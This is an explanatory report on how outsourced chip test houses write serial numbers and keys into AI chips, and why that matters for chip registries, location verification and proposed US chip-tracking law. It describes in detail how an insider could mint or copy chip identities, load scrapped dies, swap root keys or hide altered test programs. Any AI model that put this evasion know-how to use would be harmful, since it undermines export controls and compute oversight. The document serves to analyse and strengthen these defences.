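# Test programs, fuse writing and enrollment records at outsourced chip test houses

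## How an outsourced test house works and why chip identity is set there

A test house is a company that tests computer chips, and usually packages them, for the companies that sell them. The industry calls it an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firm, or OSAT. Most sellers of advanced chips own no chip factories. A designer such as Nvidia or AMD pays a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips on silicon wafers. The wafers then go through other plants that cut them up, package the pieces and test which ones work.

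A wafer carries dozens of large dies (a die is the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip), and many are defective, because one speck of dirt in the wrong place can ruin a die. A common approximation for the share of dies without defects is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. For an AI processor of about 8 square centimetres and an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, that gives e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent. Designers salvage many of the others by switching off the damaged part and selling the chip as a lesser model. Even so, a test house regularly handles genuine dies that its customer will not sell.

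The machines that test chips for defects also give the working ones their identity. While a chip is powered up for testing, the equipment writes a serial number, and often a secret key, into fuses, which are bits of memory that can't be reset once they are set. Proposals to register AI chips, check their location or query them remotely all rely on the assumption that each chip has exactly one such identity and that the designer authorised it.

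### From finished wafer to shipped part

The first electrical test of the chips themselves is wafer sort, also called chip probe. Before wafer sort, the foundry measures small test structures in the gaps between the dies to check that the process ran correctly, without powering the dies. A machine called a prober then presses the wafer against a probe card, a plate with thousands of fine contacts that touch one die or a few dies at a time. The probe card connects to the tester, or automatic test equipment (ATE), a large machine that supplies power, sends signals and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Advantest and Teradyne make most of the testers for advanced chips. The test produces a wafer map, which gives each die position a code for "pass" or for the kind of failure.

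Next, the packaging plant saws the wafer into separate dies and keeps the good ones. For a large AI processor, the plant sets the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that fits a circuit board. TSMC does much of this work itself, so a die may leave the foundry for wafer sort, return for packaging and leave again for final test.

In final test, a robot called a handler places the packaged chip in a socket, and a tester runs a longer set of checks on it, often at more than one temperature. These checks show whether packaging damaged the chip and whether the processor can reach its memory. They also determine the chip's speed grade.

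Burn-in is meant to expose chips that would fail early. The test house loads packaged chips onto boards, puts the boards in an oven and runs the chips for hours at a higher temperature and voltage than a customer would use. Many products go through final test after burn-in, some for the second time, to catch units that burn-in damaged. The order of the steps after packaging varies by product.

System-level test usually comes last. The chip sits on a board much like the customer's, starts up its own firmware and runs real software, which exposes faults that appear only when the whole chip works at once. The test house then packs the good parts and ships them where the designer specifies, often to a company that builds boards or servers.

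| Step | Who usually has custody | Main equipment | Can the equipment write fuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer sort | Foundry or test house | Prober, probe card, tester | Yes |
| Packaging | Foundry's packaging plant or an OSAT | Saws, bonding machines | No, the chip has no power |
| Final test | Test house | Handler, socket, tester | Yes |
| Burn-in | Test house | Oven, burn-in boards | Sometimes, if the board reaches the right pins |
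| System-level test | Test house, or another plant the designer picks | Customer-like boards, host computers | Yes, through the chip's own firmware |

Custody here means physical possession. In many contracts the designer already owns the wafers when they leave the foundry, but its staff may never handle a chip between the foundry and the customer.

### Fuses, keys and records

A fuse is a bit of on-chip memory that can be written only once. In the common electrical kind, the eFuse, a pulse of current permanently changes, or "blows", a thin conducting strip. The chip reads an intact strip as 0 and a blown one as 1. A bit can therefore change from 0 to 1 but not back, so blowing one more fuse can turn 0101 into 0111, but never into 0001.

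One group of fuses holds the device ID, the chip's serial number. Designers often build it from the production lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates, so that it can be traced to one position on one wafer. The device ID is not secret, and anyone who has read it can repeat it, so it can't prove a chip's identity to someone across a network.

A chip proves its identity with a device key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages and should never reveal. Anyone may have the matching public key, which is enough to check the signatures. A verifier sends the chip a random number that the verifier has never used before, the chip signs it with the device key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, an impostor cannot reuse a recording of an earlier answer.

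This exchange shows that something at the other end holds a certain key, but not that the designer had any connection to it. The device certificate provides evidence of that connection. It is the designer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. The designer learns that a given chip exists from its enrollment record, which contains the chip's device ID and its public key or certificate. The designer keeps these records in a database, the registry, and can later check chips against it.

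### Why the tester does the writing

A foundry prints every die of a product from the same set of masks, so the dies all leave fabrication with the same circuits and built-in data, and none has a serial number. Giving each die its own identity requires a separate power and data connection to each one.

The tester is the first machine to have both. It is also the last machine to handle every unit, because finished chips soon go to several board factories. It already has to write fuses. Large chips contain spare memory rows, and the tester records in fuses which spares replace which broken rows. It stores voltage settings and speed grades the same way. Adding a serial number takes only a little more time, since the tester is already in contact with the die and logging a result for it. The designer can also avoid assigning an identity to a die that has just failed.

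The designer does not have to write everything in one place. Some fuses can wait until final test, and the designer can have keys written later still, at system-level test or on the board. A physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a number from tiny random differences between dies, can remove the need to write a key at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips, lists PUFs as a possible basis for chip identification but reports that their security and feasibility need further research. A PUF would still leave a role for the test house, because some machine has to switch the chip on, read out a response or a public key for the first time, and report to the designer that it came from a genuine chip.

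This arrangement is convenient, but it puts the machine that sets a chip's identity in a contractor's building, where the contractor's staff operate it. Nothing on a chip that has just received its key shows whether the designer ordered the run that produced it.

### Minting, copying and relabelling

Minting means obtaining a valid identity for a chip, or an imitation of one, without the designer's authorisation. Suppose a die fails wafer sort because part of it is broken, and the test house records it as scrap. An employee takes it from the scrap bin, has it packaged, and runs it through the fuse-writing step as though it had passed. The equipment gives it a new device ID, device key and proper certificate. Every signature is valid, and no other chip has the same identity.

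Copying means giving two devices the same identity. An employee might save the device key that the equipment sends to a good chip, then write the same key and device ID into a second chip. Instead of a second chip, an ordinary server with the stolen key can also answer challenges as if it were the first chip.

Relabelling a package is an older fraud than minting or copying. A dealer grinds the markings off a chip and prints on those of a more expensive model. This doesn't change the fuses inside, so a buyer can find the mismatch by reading the device ID electronically. Minting and copying, by contrast, change the result of that electronic check.

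Minting, copying and relabelling also leave different totals. Say the designer authorised 1,000 chips and the registry has 1,000 entries. If an insider mints one extra identity and gets it enrolled, there are 1,001 devices and 1,001 entries, all different. If an insider copies an identity onto an extra chip, there are 1,001 devices but still 1,000 entries, and two devices share one entry. Relabelling leaves both numbers at 1,000. Searching the registry for duplicates will therefore never find a minted chip; that requires comparing the registry with the number of dies the foundry made. An insider may also mint a certificate without getting it into the registry. The chip then passes if the verifier checks only the certificate, but fails if the verifier looks up the entry.

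### Who tests AI chips

The large outside firms include ASE and King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), both Taiwanese, and Amkor, which is American. ASE and Amkor are best known for packaging, while KYEC specialises in testing. Press reports commonly name Nvidia as KYEC's largest customer. Designers seldom publish which plant tests which product, so reliable market shares for AI chips alone are hard to find.

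KYEC's main plants are in Taiwan, but part of the work is due to move to Texas. On 10 July 2026 the company approved an investment of up to 1.4 billion US dollars in a US plant (Wang, 2026, *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity*, Digitimes). The plant is KYEC's largest expansion abroad, and the company says it aims to help fill a growing US shortage of packaging and testing capacity. In November, after the midterm elections had raised doubts about the future of US policy on AI, KYEC's general manager, Gauss Chang, said the project was still on schedule (Wang, 2026, *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track*).

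US officials could visit a plant in the United States more easily, but the test house would still run the testers, and the designer would have to install its test software and supply of keys at one more site. US export rules already distinguish approved test houses from others, but approving a company is different from controlling each chip's identity.

Chang also said that rapidly rising chip prices and shorter product cycles are changing the value of testing, as Wang reported in *KYEC warns AI demand is amplifying semiconductor supply-chain risks* (2026). Chang was talking about capacity and demand, but higher prices also make a die from the scrap bin worth more to anyone who can give it a working identity.

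### What registries, location checks and attestation need

A registry needs a separate entry for every genuine chip. Ansari compares such a registry, which would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, to nuclear material accounting and rates it as feasible in the near term. Location checks also need a secret key, which the chip uses to sign challenges from servers at known places. The delay before each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this private key the main security issue for location checks, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. Remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report on the software it is running, needs both the device key and a certificate that ties the key to real hardware, since a report from an imitation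 is worthless. Nvidia's H100 processor already has a commercial version of remote attestation. Ansari, following a RAND report, describes it as relying on keys fused onto the processor "at manufacture".

That phrase doesn't specify which company writes the keys or on which machine, and this matters most for location checks. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari considers this harder to cheat than GPS, and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. However, the check locates whatever device holds the key. If a machine in a permitted country holds a copy of the key, it can reply in time while the original chip runs somewhere else. A minted chip can also avoid the check, because the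 designer never sold it and so has no recorded buyer who could be asked to have it checked.

Ansari sees the small number of advanced factories as an advantage for chip registries, with fewer than two dozen making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. But dies leave these factories without serial numbers, so a registry can count wafers there but depends on whoever runs the testers to tie each die to an identity. Scher and Thiergart come closer to addressing this dependence by making a secure supply chain a condition of any on-chip location check, including assurance that chips leave manufacturing with the right mechanisms in them.

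### The law in December 2026

No US law in force in December 2026 requires AI chips to pass such checks. Export controls restrict who may buy the most powerful chips, but Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide no way to verify where a chip went after its sale.

The main bill that would change this is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In a statement released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chair of the House's select committee on China praised the bill for "implementing location verification".

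Supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. In July an amendment to the Senate's version was set to include it and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report on Senator Banks's website. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. The defence bill had not become law by then, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, is still a bill for introduction.

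The chip industry disputes that the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking; Nvidia did not comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a tool announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) noted. The tool is some evidence that the networking side is manageable, but it doesn't show whether a check would hold up against an owner who wants to cheat.

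Even if the bill passes, it may not lead to cryptographic checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal experience, quotes the March version, in which a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman reads this as giving the Commerce Department a choice of about four options, any one of which is enough. Rehman objects that owners who can foresee an inspection can move their chips beforehand.

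The options also depend on different parts of a chip's identity. An inspector checking chips against a list needs device IDs that are unique and hard to alter, while a signal from the chip requires a device key that exists in only one place. A written assurance from the company is only as reliable as the company's records. The March text gives the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to impose the requirement, so a law signed in December 2026 might not bind exporters until December 2027.

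## What a test program contains and who can change it

A test program is the software and data that control a tester for one product at one test step. A chip that goes through wafer sort, final test and system-level test needs at least three programs. Engineers revise each one many times as they learn which tests catch real faults. The chip's designer usually writes the programs because the work requires detailed knowledge of the circuits. A program for a large processor can contain thousands of tests and many gigabytes of data.

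The program usually also controls what goes into the fuses, so someone who can alter it may be able to change the chip's serial number, security settings or even keys.

### Contents of the package

The test flow sets the order of the tests and when to stop early, for example when a chip draws so much current that it must have a short circuit. Each test uses signal patterns, which are long tables of the ones and zeros sent to the chip's pins and the outputs expected from a good chip. Voltage and timing settings control the voltage the tester supplies and when it sends and reads each signal. Pass limits define which measurements count as a pass. Sorting rules use the test results to assign each chip a code, or bin, which the handler uses to put the chip in the tray for full-speed parts, slower parts or scrap. Logging settings determine which results the tester saves.

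A test program that also gives chips their identity needs more steps. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, lists four jobs for the test of the packaged chip: moving it out of its test state, writing the fuses that differ between product versions, personalisation (giving each chip its own data and secrets), and loading the factory firmware.

For these jobs the package contains a fuse map, which lists the meaning of each fuse, and a fuse writer, which determines and writes the values. Part of the fuse writer often runs on the chip. The tester sends a small firmware program through JTAG, a standard port for testing and debugging, and the chip's processor runs it to blow the fuses. The package may also contain scripts and keys for personalisation, and unlock tokens, long numbers that work like passwords for the chip's test functions.

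| Item | Must it stay secret? | What an alteration could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test flow | No | Skip a check, or reach the fuse writer after a failure |
| Signal patterns | Only if they contain a token | Hide a fault, or send the chip an extra command |
| Voltage and timing settings | No | Leave fuses only partly blown |
| Pass limits | No | Turn a failure into a pass |
| Sorting rules | No | Send working chips to the scrap bin, or failed ones to the good tray |
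| Logging settings | No | Remove the record of a run |
| Fuse map | No | Put a value in the wrong place, or leave a protection off |
| Fuse writer and chip firmware | Only if they contain a key | Write an ID or setting that the designer never chose |
| Unlock tokens | Yes | Leave a chip that nobody can unlock later |
| Personalisation scripts | Only if they contain a password | Give one chip's data to another |
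| Personalisation keys | Yes | Give a chip a key that someone else knows |

Designers usually treat the whole package as confidential, because test patterns and limits reveal a lot about a chip's circuits and defects. But reading the package is not enough to create an identity. OpenTitan publishes the source code of its fuse writer. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* includes the complete fuse map of Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for data-centre chips. The security of these designs has to come from secret tokens and keys, and from some assurance that nobody has altered the rest.

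OpenTitan's code shows why the second condition matters. The final-test firmware, in *sram_ft_individualize.c*, waits for the tester's host computer to send a device ID, then passes it to a routine in *individualize.c*. The routine first checks whether an earlier step left an ID in the chip's flash, a rewritable memory. If so, the two IDs must match. If not, the routine checks only that the new ID is not all zeros. It then writes the ID into a group of fuses and locks the group against further writing. Anyone who controls the host computer can therefore choose the ID of a chip that has no earlier one, without altering the firmware.

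The same routine sets three hardware switches, one of which disables a late way of turning on the debug functions. If a revision of the routine set that switch wrongly, the chips could still pass every functional test.

### Secrets within a test house's reach

*Site Security Target for ASE ChungLi Lite* (Hsu, 2023) lists what one of ASE's Taiwanese plants has to protect: wafers and dice, masks, rejected parts, test programs with their documentation, the boards that connect chips to the testers, development data, and the "scripts, data and keys" for personalisation. Hsu does not distinguish assets that must stay secret from those that must only stay unaltered. The client partly decides this, because ASE's rule is to encrypt electronic data, such as a test program, if the client has classified it as sensitive.

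A file's classification can also change when an engineer adds something to it. UTAC's *Public Site Security Target* (2020), which describes a test house in Singapore, notes that test programs may include authentication data. Once a program that anyone could safely read contains a password, it becomes secret, and every engineer with a copy has the password. Designers can reduce this problem by having the tester fetch secrets from a separate server during the run.

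Other secrets are on the chip. *CWE-1297*, which three Intel employees submitted in 2020, covers these. It is an entry in a public list of common software and hardware weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a non-profit organisation. A chip arrives at the test house vulnerable, with many of its test and debug modes still open. MITRE gives three ways such a secret could get out: the test house might share it by accident, since it serves many customers; an outsider might break into the test house's computers; or an employee might steal it. Non-disclosure agreements are the usual protection, but they do not physically prevent any of these.

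MITRE gives the hypothetical example of a preproduction chip that stores a key able to unlock every chip of its generation. If the test house leaks the key, all of those chips are exposed. MITRE recommends erasing secrets from the chip's memory before it goes to the test house, and designing the chip so that an unlock request opens only that chip. It rates these measures as moderately effective.

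Caliptra follows this advice with one exception. Its fuse map reserves space for eleven 16-byte tokens that move a chip between stages of its life, and the tester writes them into fuses, so each chip can have its own. The token that first unlocks a blank chip is instead a constant in the circuit design, because a blank chip has no written fuses yet. Every chip of that design therefore has the same one, and any test program that starts from blank chips needs it. If it leaked, someone with stolen blank dies could begin the same procedure as the test house, but the leak would not reveal device keys, which don't exist at that stage.

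OpenTitan's fuse writer stores only hashes of the tokens in the chip's fuses. A hash is a short number calculated from data in a way that nobody can practically reverse, so reading the fuses does not reveal the tokens. The tester still needs the token itself to unlock the chip again.

### From the designer to the tester

UTAC and ASE published their descriptions for security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of technology. Both cover security chips, such as those in smart cards, and buyers of these chips have long paid for strict controls. Comparable public accounts for AI processors are hard to find. These documents show what a careful site can do, but a site that tests AI chips may do more or less.

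UTAC receives new test program revisions over an encrypted file-transfer connection, and each customer has its own user name and password. Senders must sign and encrypt sensitive files, and UTAC assigns the decryption keys to individual employees. UTAC also advertises dedicated transfer channels for test programs and separate, firewalled network connections on its website.

UTAC's product engineers then try out the program. If something looks wrong, they stop and send the customer their observations and data. The customer corrects the program and sends another revision. This leaves the editing to the designer, which is good for security but can be slow. When a one-line correction is holding up expensive chips, both companies have a reason to let the site make small fixes itself.

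The trial mainly checks that the program works. UTAC makes the customer responsible for the "secure behavior of the provided programs", so a site engineer who finds that a program runs properly has no duty to ask why it writes a particular fuse. If someone at the designer put a back door in the program, the site is unlikely to find it.

The site also makes a sample lot before full production. At ASE, production can start only after the client has accepted this lot. If ASE is to personalise the chips, it sends finished samples to the client and waits for confirmation that the data are correct. This check is valuable because the client can examine the fuses on its own equipment, but it covers only the samples and the version of the program used to make them.

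UTAC keeps the approved program on a server in an isolated network. Each production lot travels with a barcoded document. At wafer sort, the operator scans the barcode, and the production system looks up the lot and compares its details with a database that lists the right program for each product. If they match, the system downloads the program to the tester. At final test, the scan selects the program revision, which the tester fetches from the isolated server. Once the program is running, the tester gets the chips' keys from another server, which the customer controls.

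The operator never types a file name or picks a program from a list, so this procedure should prevent most mix-ups. Hsu describes much the same arrangement at ASE, where the work order determines which program the tester loads. But both documents present automatic loading only as a defence against accidental changes. Both also describe the threat of an outsider who bribes or pressures an employee, and neither lists program release or automatic loading as a defence against it. The defences they list are staff checks and training, counting of parts, encrypted transfers, control of scrap, and regular reviews.

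The barcode identifies a document, and UTAC's description of the scan includes no step that ties the document to the wafers or chips in the machine. An employee could scan the document of a good lot and load rejected chips. The system would then select the right program for the product, and every file check would succeed. Many wafer probers can read the number engraved on a wafer, which would expose the switch at wafer sort. Packaged chips are harder to tell apart unless the program starts by reading an ID from an earlier step and comparing it with the list for that lot.

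### Who decides that a change is minor

Once a product is in production, the ASE site handles minor changes itself, but the chip designer, as the client, must acknowledge major ones. A designated ASE team, with specialists for each part of the service, decides which changes are major. UTAC has written procedures that separate minor from major changes and involve the client "if required". Neither company publishes its criteria.

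So at ASE, whoever wants to make a change also decides whether to tell the client. "Acknowledge" may also mean less than "approve", depending on the contract.

It's not clear how far ASE's rule applies to the test program itself. Hsu writes in one place that ASE may develop a functional test from the client's specification, and in another that customers provide all test programs and that ASE does not develop, analyse or debug any. If customers provide every program, ASE's minor changes may concern only the surrounding process, such as the equipment or the order of the steps. If ASE writes some tests, its engineers can also change code. UTAC offers both arrangements. A designer needs to settle this in its own contract.

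Engineers trying to improve production are also likely to judge a change by its effect on output, which is a poor guide to its effect on chip identities. For example, if a worn socket makes bad contact, the site might raise the number of automatic retries from one to three. If every attempt requests a new identity from the key server, a single chip can then use up four identities, and an insider may find a use for the three spares. Turning off some logging to save disk space is another small change, but it could greatly reduce what an auditor can later find.

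Instead of letting the site decide which changes are major, the designer could list the parts that affect identity, such as the fuse map, fuse writer, chip firmware, retry rules and logging settings, and define every change to them as major. It would still need a technical check that nobody had changed those parts without labelling the change as major.

The Common Criteria rules that both sites follow add some protection. The person who accepts an item into the controlled system can't be the person who developed it, and the system must record the author, date and time of each change. But when the designer writes the program, any employee of the test house meets the first requirement, so it forces two site employees to cooperate only if one of them wrote the change.

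### Who can read, edit, select or rerun a program

Both sites give each computer user a personal account, with rights limited to what the job needs. Neither publishes a list of the rights each job gets. The entries below combine the two sites' rules with common industry practice, and real sites will differ.

| Role | Read | Edit | Select | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's test engineer | Yes, including the source code | Yes, by sending a new revision | Approves revisions, but seldom controls the tester | Can ask the site to do it |
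| Site test engineer | Usually | Minor changes, if the contract allows them | Yes, in engineering mode | Yes |
| Operator | No | No | Only by scanning a barcode | Yes, within the retest rules |
| Production-system administrator | Yes, unless the files are encrypted | Not part of the job, but can replace files | Yes, by changing the database | Can reopen a finished lot |
| Tester vendor's service staff | Sometimes, during repairs | Not part of the job, but may reach the tester's own copy | Yes, during maintenance | Yes, normally on sample parts |
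| Subcontractor | Only if the work involves production computers | No, unless maintenance rights allow it | No | No |

The operator handles the most chips but has the fewest access rights. The administrator, who may never touch a chip, can replace a test program or change the database entry that links a product to a program revision. An operator who follows every rule will then run the wrong program. The administrator may also be able to edit the record of changes, unless the system immediately sends a copy to someone else.

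Site test engineers need more freedom because they have to investigate faults. Testers generally have a restricted mode for production and an engineering mode in which the user can change a limit, skip a test or repeat one step. On Teradyne's machines, engineers write much of the program in Excel workbooks with code attached, so changing a limit can be as easy as editing a cell. Such changes are harmless on sample parts with dummy keys, but much riskier if the tester can reach the server that holds the real keys while it is in engineering mode.

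Nearly everyone who works with the tester needs to rerun programs, because dirty contacts make good chips fail and a second attempt often succeeds. OpenTitan's *Testplan* for manufacturing tests requires the production environment to support reruns "whenever possible". OpenTitan's fuse writer skips any group of fuses that is already locked and reports success. A rerun therefore writes those fuses on a blank chip but leaves them unchanged on a finished one. Reruns are so common that an auditor can't treat one as suspicious by itself.

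Service staff and subcontractors are difficult to control because their work often bypasses the normal safeguards. Hsu warns that maintenance may require access to computers with sensitive data, and that ordinary security measures may fail when the work involves special tools or a dedicated network connection. Teradyne says it is committed to SEMI 6566, an industry specification for keeping malware off production equipment, which covers network access, removable media, upgrades, support work and disk replacement. Replacing disks also puts secrecy at risk, because a technician who takes away a faulty disk may be taking a copy of the program and any tokens in it.

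### Ways to check for alterations

The simplest check uses file hashes. The designer or the site calculates a hash of every file at release, and the server recalculates it before sending the file to a tester. Changing even one bit produces a completely different hash. yieldWerx, which sells software for managing test data, offers these checksums in its *Test Program/Recipe Management*. It also offers separate engineering, qualification and production releases and a way to send updates to outside test houses. The company says its product ensures there are "no unauthorized changes" to programs.

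The hash check is only as reliable as its list of reference hashes. An administrator who can change both the file and the list can make them match, so the designer should keep its own copy of the list. The server also doesn't detect changes made after the file leaves it. An engineer can change a value in the tester's memory without altering the server's copy. The check also misses files that aren't on the list, such as shared code libraries or the tester's system software.

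The designer can solve the problem of the reference list by signing the hashes with a private key that never leaves its premises. The tester then uses the matching public key to reject any package without a valid signature. The site's administrator can still replace the file but can't produce a new signature for it. UTAC's signature requirement for file transfers provides similar protection while a program is in transit to the site. However, UTAC describes no hash or signature check when the tester later loads the program, so it is unclear whether UTAC could detect an alteration on its server.

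Because the test house owns the tester, someone with full control of the tester's computer can still replace the designer's public key or turn such a check off. Both UTAC and ASE exclude the integrity of production machines from their lists of assets, although both say that they have other measures to protect it. A signature also does not stop an insider from loading an old revision, because the designer's signature on it is still valid. To prevent this, the tester needs a current list of permitted revisions. Some settings have to stay unsigned, such as the small corrections that make two testers give the same reading.

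A program can also have a valid signature without anyone at the designer having read it. In the procedure that OpenTitan's *Signing Guide* demonstrates, a tool calculates a hash for each firmware file, creates a signature from the hash and attaches it to the file. Whoever holds the signing key can do this without looking at the code, so a file that already contains a back door will still get a valid signature.

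Firmware signatures that the chip checks are harder to get around, because the designer built the check into the silicon and the test site can't reconfigure it as it can a tester. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* requires all code that the chip runs to be signed by the chip's owner or by the company that originally set the chip up, at least until the start-up process reaches the owner's own code. But a new chip isn't ready to apply these rules. It first runs firmware that the tester loads into its working memory through JTAG, and OpenTitan describes a much weaker check for this firmware.

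In that check, start-up code calculates a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) of the program and compares it with a value from the host computer. A CRC is good at catching accidental errors, and a 32-bit CRC misses only about one random error in 4 billion. It doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the program can calculate the new CRC, and the host computer supplies the value for comparison. The start-up code is also part of the program that the tester loads, so an attacker could leave the check out.

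This early firmware writes the device ID and, according to OpenTitan's *Provisioning System*, sets the root keys for secure boot, which the chip will use to check signatures. An attacker who alters this firmware could install their own root key, so that the chip treats their later firmware as genuine. Caliptra depends on the tester in a similar way, since the tester writes the hashes of the keys that the chip later uses to verify its firmware.

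OpenTitan writes the device's own secrets only after closing the test and debug ports, so someone who merely listens through JTAG can't read them. This doesn't help if the chip already trusts the wrong root key.

Chip-checked signatures also don't cover anything used only on the tester, such as pass limits, sorting rules and logging settings. None of these checks would detect a false device ID given to genuine firmware, because the ID is an input that changes with every chip. To catch one, the designer would have to compare each ID with a list of those it had issued.

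### Traces of an unrecorded change

A careful insider who changed the test program would restore the original after the run. The server's files would then match the designer's copy, so an auditor needs evidence from the run itself or from the chips.

The designer can start by checking the tester's logs, which usually identify the program and revision. Many also include the pass limits beside each measurement, but even without them, the designer can apply its own limits to the raw measurements. If the limit for leakage current is 2.0 amperes and a chip passed at 2.3, either somebody changed the limit or the tester applied it wrongly. A sudden change in test time can show that the program skipped a step. These checks fail if the insider also edited the logs or turned logging off, though a gap in the records should raise suspicion.

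The personalisation firmware in OpenTitan's *ft_personalize.c* records its own hash in the log, using a measurement from the chip's start-up. The designer can compare this with the hash of the release, which would immediately reveal honest mistakes such as running last month's firmware. Deliberately altered firmware could log the expected hash instead of its own, so a match is convincing only if the chip would have rejected firmware with a bad signature.

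The same firmware also calculates hashes of four groups of fuses and puts them into the chip's first certificate. One of these groups holds secure-boot keys, so a substituted root key should produce a certificate different from the expected one. But the three hardware switches, including the one for late debugging, are in a group that the firmware doesn't hash. It also uses planned values instead of real ones for fields that it will write only at the end of personalisation. Altered firmware could also report the fuse values the designer expects instead of the real ones.

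A better check is to read the fuses again on equipment that the test house doesn't control, because the insider can't undo a blown fuse the way they can restore a file. Microchip offers something comparable for its field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures. Microchip's *FPGA Programmed Content Integrity Checking and Programming File Tracking using Cryptographic Digests* (2025) explains that the company's tools calculate hashes of the programming file, which the owner can use to verify what a finished device contains. A designer could do the same for most fuses in a sample of finished chips. The chip should never reveal its secret fuses, so for those the designer can only check that the chip's public key matches the designer's records.

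If an insider uses the approved, unaltered program to create an identity for a scrapped die, reading the die's fuses won't expose the misuse, because they will look exactly as the designer intended. The evidence would be an extra run in the tester's log, an extra request to the key server or a die missing from the scrap count.

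## Blowing the fuses in the right order

Even an approved fuse writer has to write its values in the right order, because every write is permanent and some writes block the access the tester needs for the others. A mistake can leave a dead chip or, worse for the designer, a working chip with a protection missing.

### Writing and checking a value

The common eFuse originated in work at IBM and Infineon by Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, published in 2002 as *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides*. Their fuse is a silicon strip about 1.2 micrometres long, coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that conducts well. A pulse of about 10 milliamperes lasting 200 microseconds heats the strip to roughly 850°C and pushes metal atoms towards one end, leaving a gap in the coating. The resistance rises from about 120 ohms to a few million ohms, so a simple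 circuit can detect whether the fuse has blown.

When the team used a stronger pulse, the strip ruptured within 5 microseconds. They considered this a worse way to blow a fuse because ruptured links behave inconsistently and can change as the chip heats and cools. The patent *Reliable electrical fuse with localized programming* also notes that the process is sensitive to power supply variations. A wrong voltage setting in the test program could therefore produce a bit that reads correctly on the test floor and incorrectly a year later.

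Later designs are faster. An IBM memory described in *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) takes 20 microseconds to blow each fuse. If half the bits of a 256-bit device ID are 1s, blowing their fuses one at a time takes less than 3 milliseconds.

OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* sets out the full cycle for writing fuses on its security chip. The fuse writer checks that the fuse controller is idle, gives it 32 or 64 bits of data and an address, and sends a write command. It waits for the controller to finish, checks for an error, then reads the value back and compares it with the intended one. If the chip copies the value into its registers at start-up, the fuse writer also resets the chip and checks the copy. A mismatch may mean that the chip is faulty and has to be scrapped.

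The chip also stores extra bits for error correction. OpenTitan adds 6 check bits to every 16 bits of data, enough for a standard code that corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Because of these check bits, writing a word twice can ruin a chip. In a simpler code, a single check bit makes the total number of 1s even, so the data 0001 needs a check bit of 1. If someone later blows one more fuse to make the data 0011, the check bit should be 0, but its fuse is already blown. The chip will then find an error every time it reads that word.

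OpenTitan's controller returns an error if a write would clear a bit that is already blown, but the word may already be inconsistent by then. Software must therefore keep track of which words it has written, and OpenTitan warns that writing a word twice can make the device useless. Microchip's *Writing OTP Words* gives a similar warning for one of the company's chips, where the error appears the next time the chip reads the word.

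Some values have to change more than once, so designers store them differently. The RP2350, a small processor from Raspberry Pi, keeps three copies of its lock bits and uses the majority value, according to *Struct rp_pac::otp_data_raw::OtpDataRaw*, documentation from the open-source project Embassy. Each lock bit can then change from 0 to 1 without invalidating any check bits.

### Locks and digests

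Unblown bits can still become 1s, so a value isn't final until the chip blocks further writes. OpenTitan divides its fuses into eleven groups. Ten of them end with a 64-bit digest, a number calculated from the group's contents. A nonzero digest locks its group.

The chip's hardware calculates the digest for the groups that hold the device ID, the hardware switches and the secrets, and later uses it to detect corruption. For the groups that hold software settings, software chooses how to calculate the digest, and the hardware checks only that it isn't zero. Any nonzero value locks these groups, so a lock doesn't show that their contents are correct.

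A lock takes effect only at the next reset. If the fuse writer adds a value after the hardware has calculated the digest but before the reset, the digest no longer matches the contents and the chip will probably never work again.

The root key is the secret from which the chip derives its device key. Locking the group that contains the root key also hides it from software. The same lock blocks access to a second secret in flash memory, so the fuse writer has to store that secret before locking the group. The eleventh group has no lock because it records the chip's life-cycle state, which may still have to change after the sale.

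### Life-cycle states and unlock tokens

A chip's life-cycle state determines which of its functions work. The hardware reads the state from the fuses at power-up, and the chip can never return to an earlier state. The table follows OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*.

| State | What works | How the chip gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Nothing except a change of state | Leaves the foundry like this |
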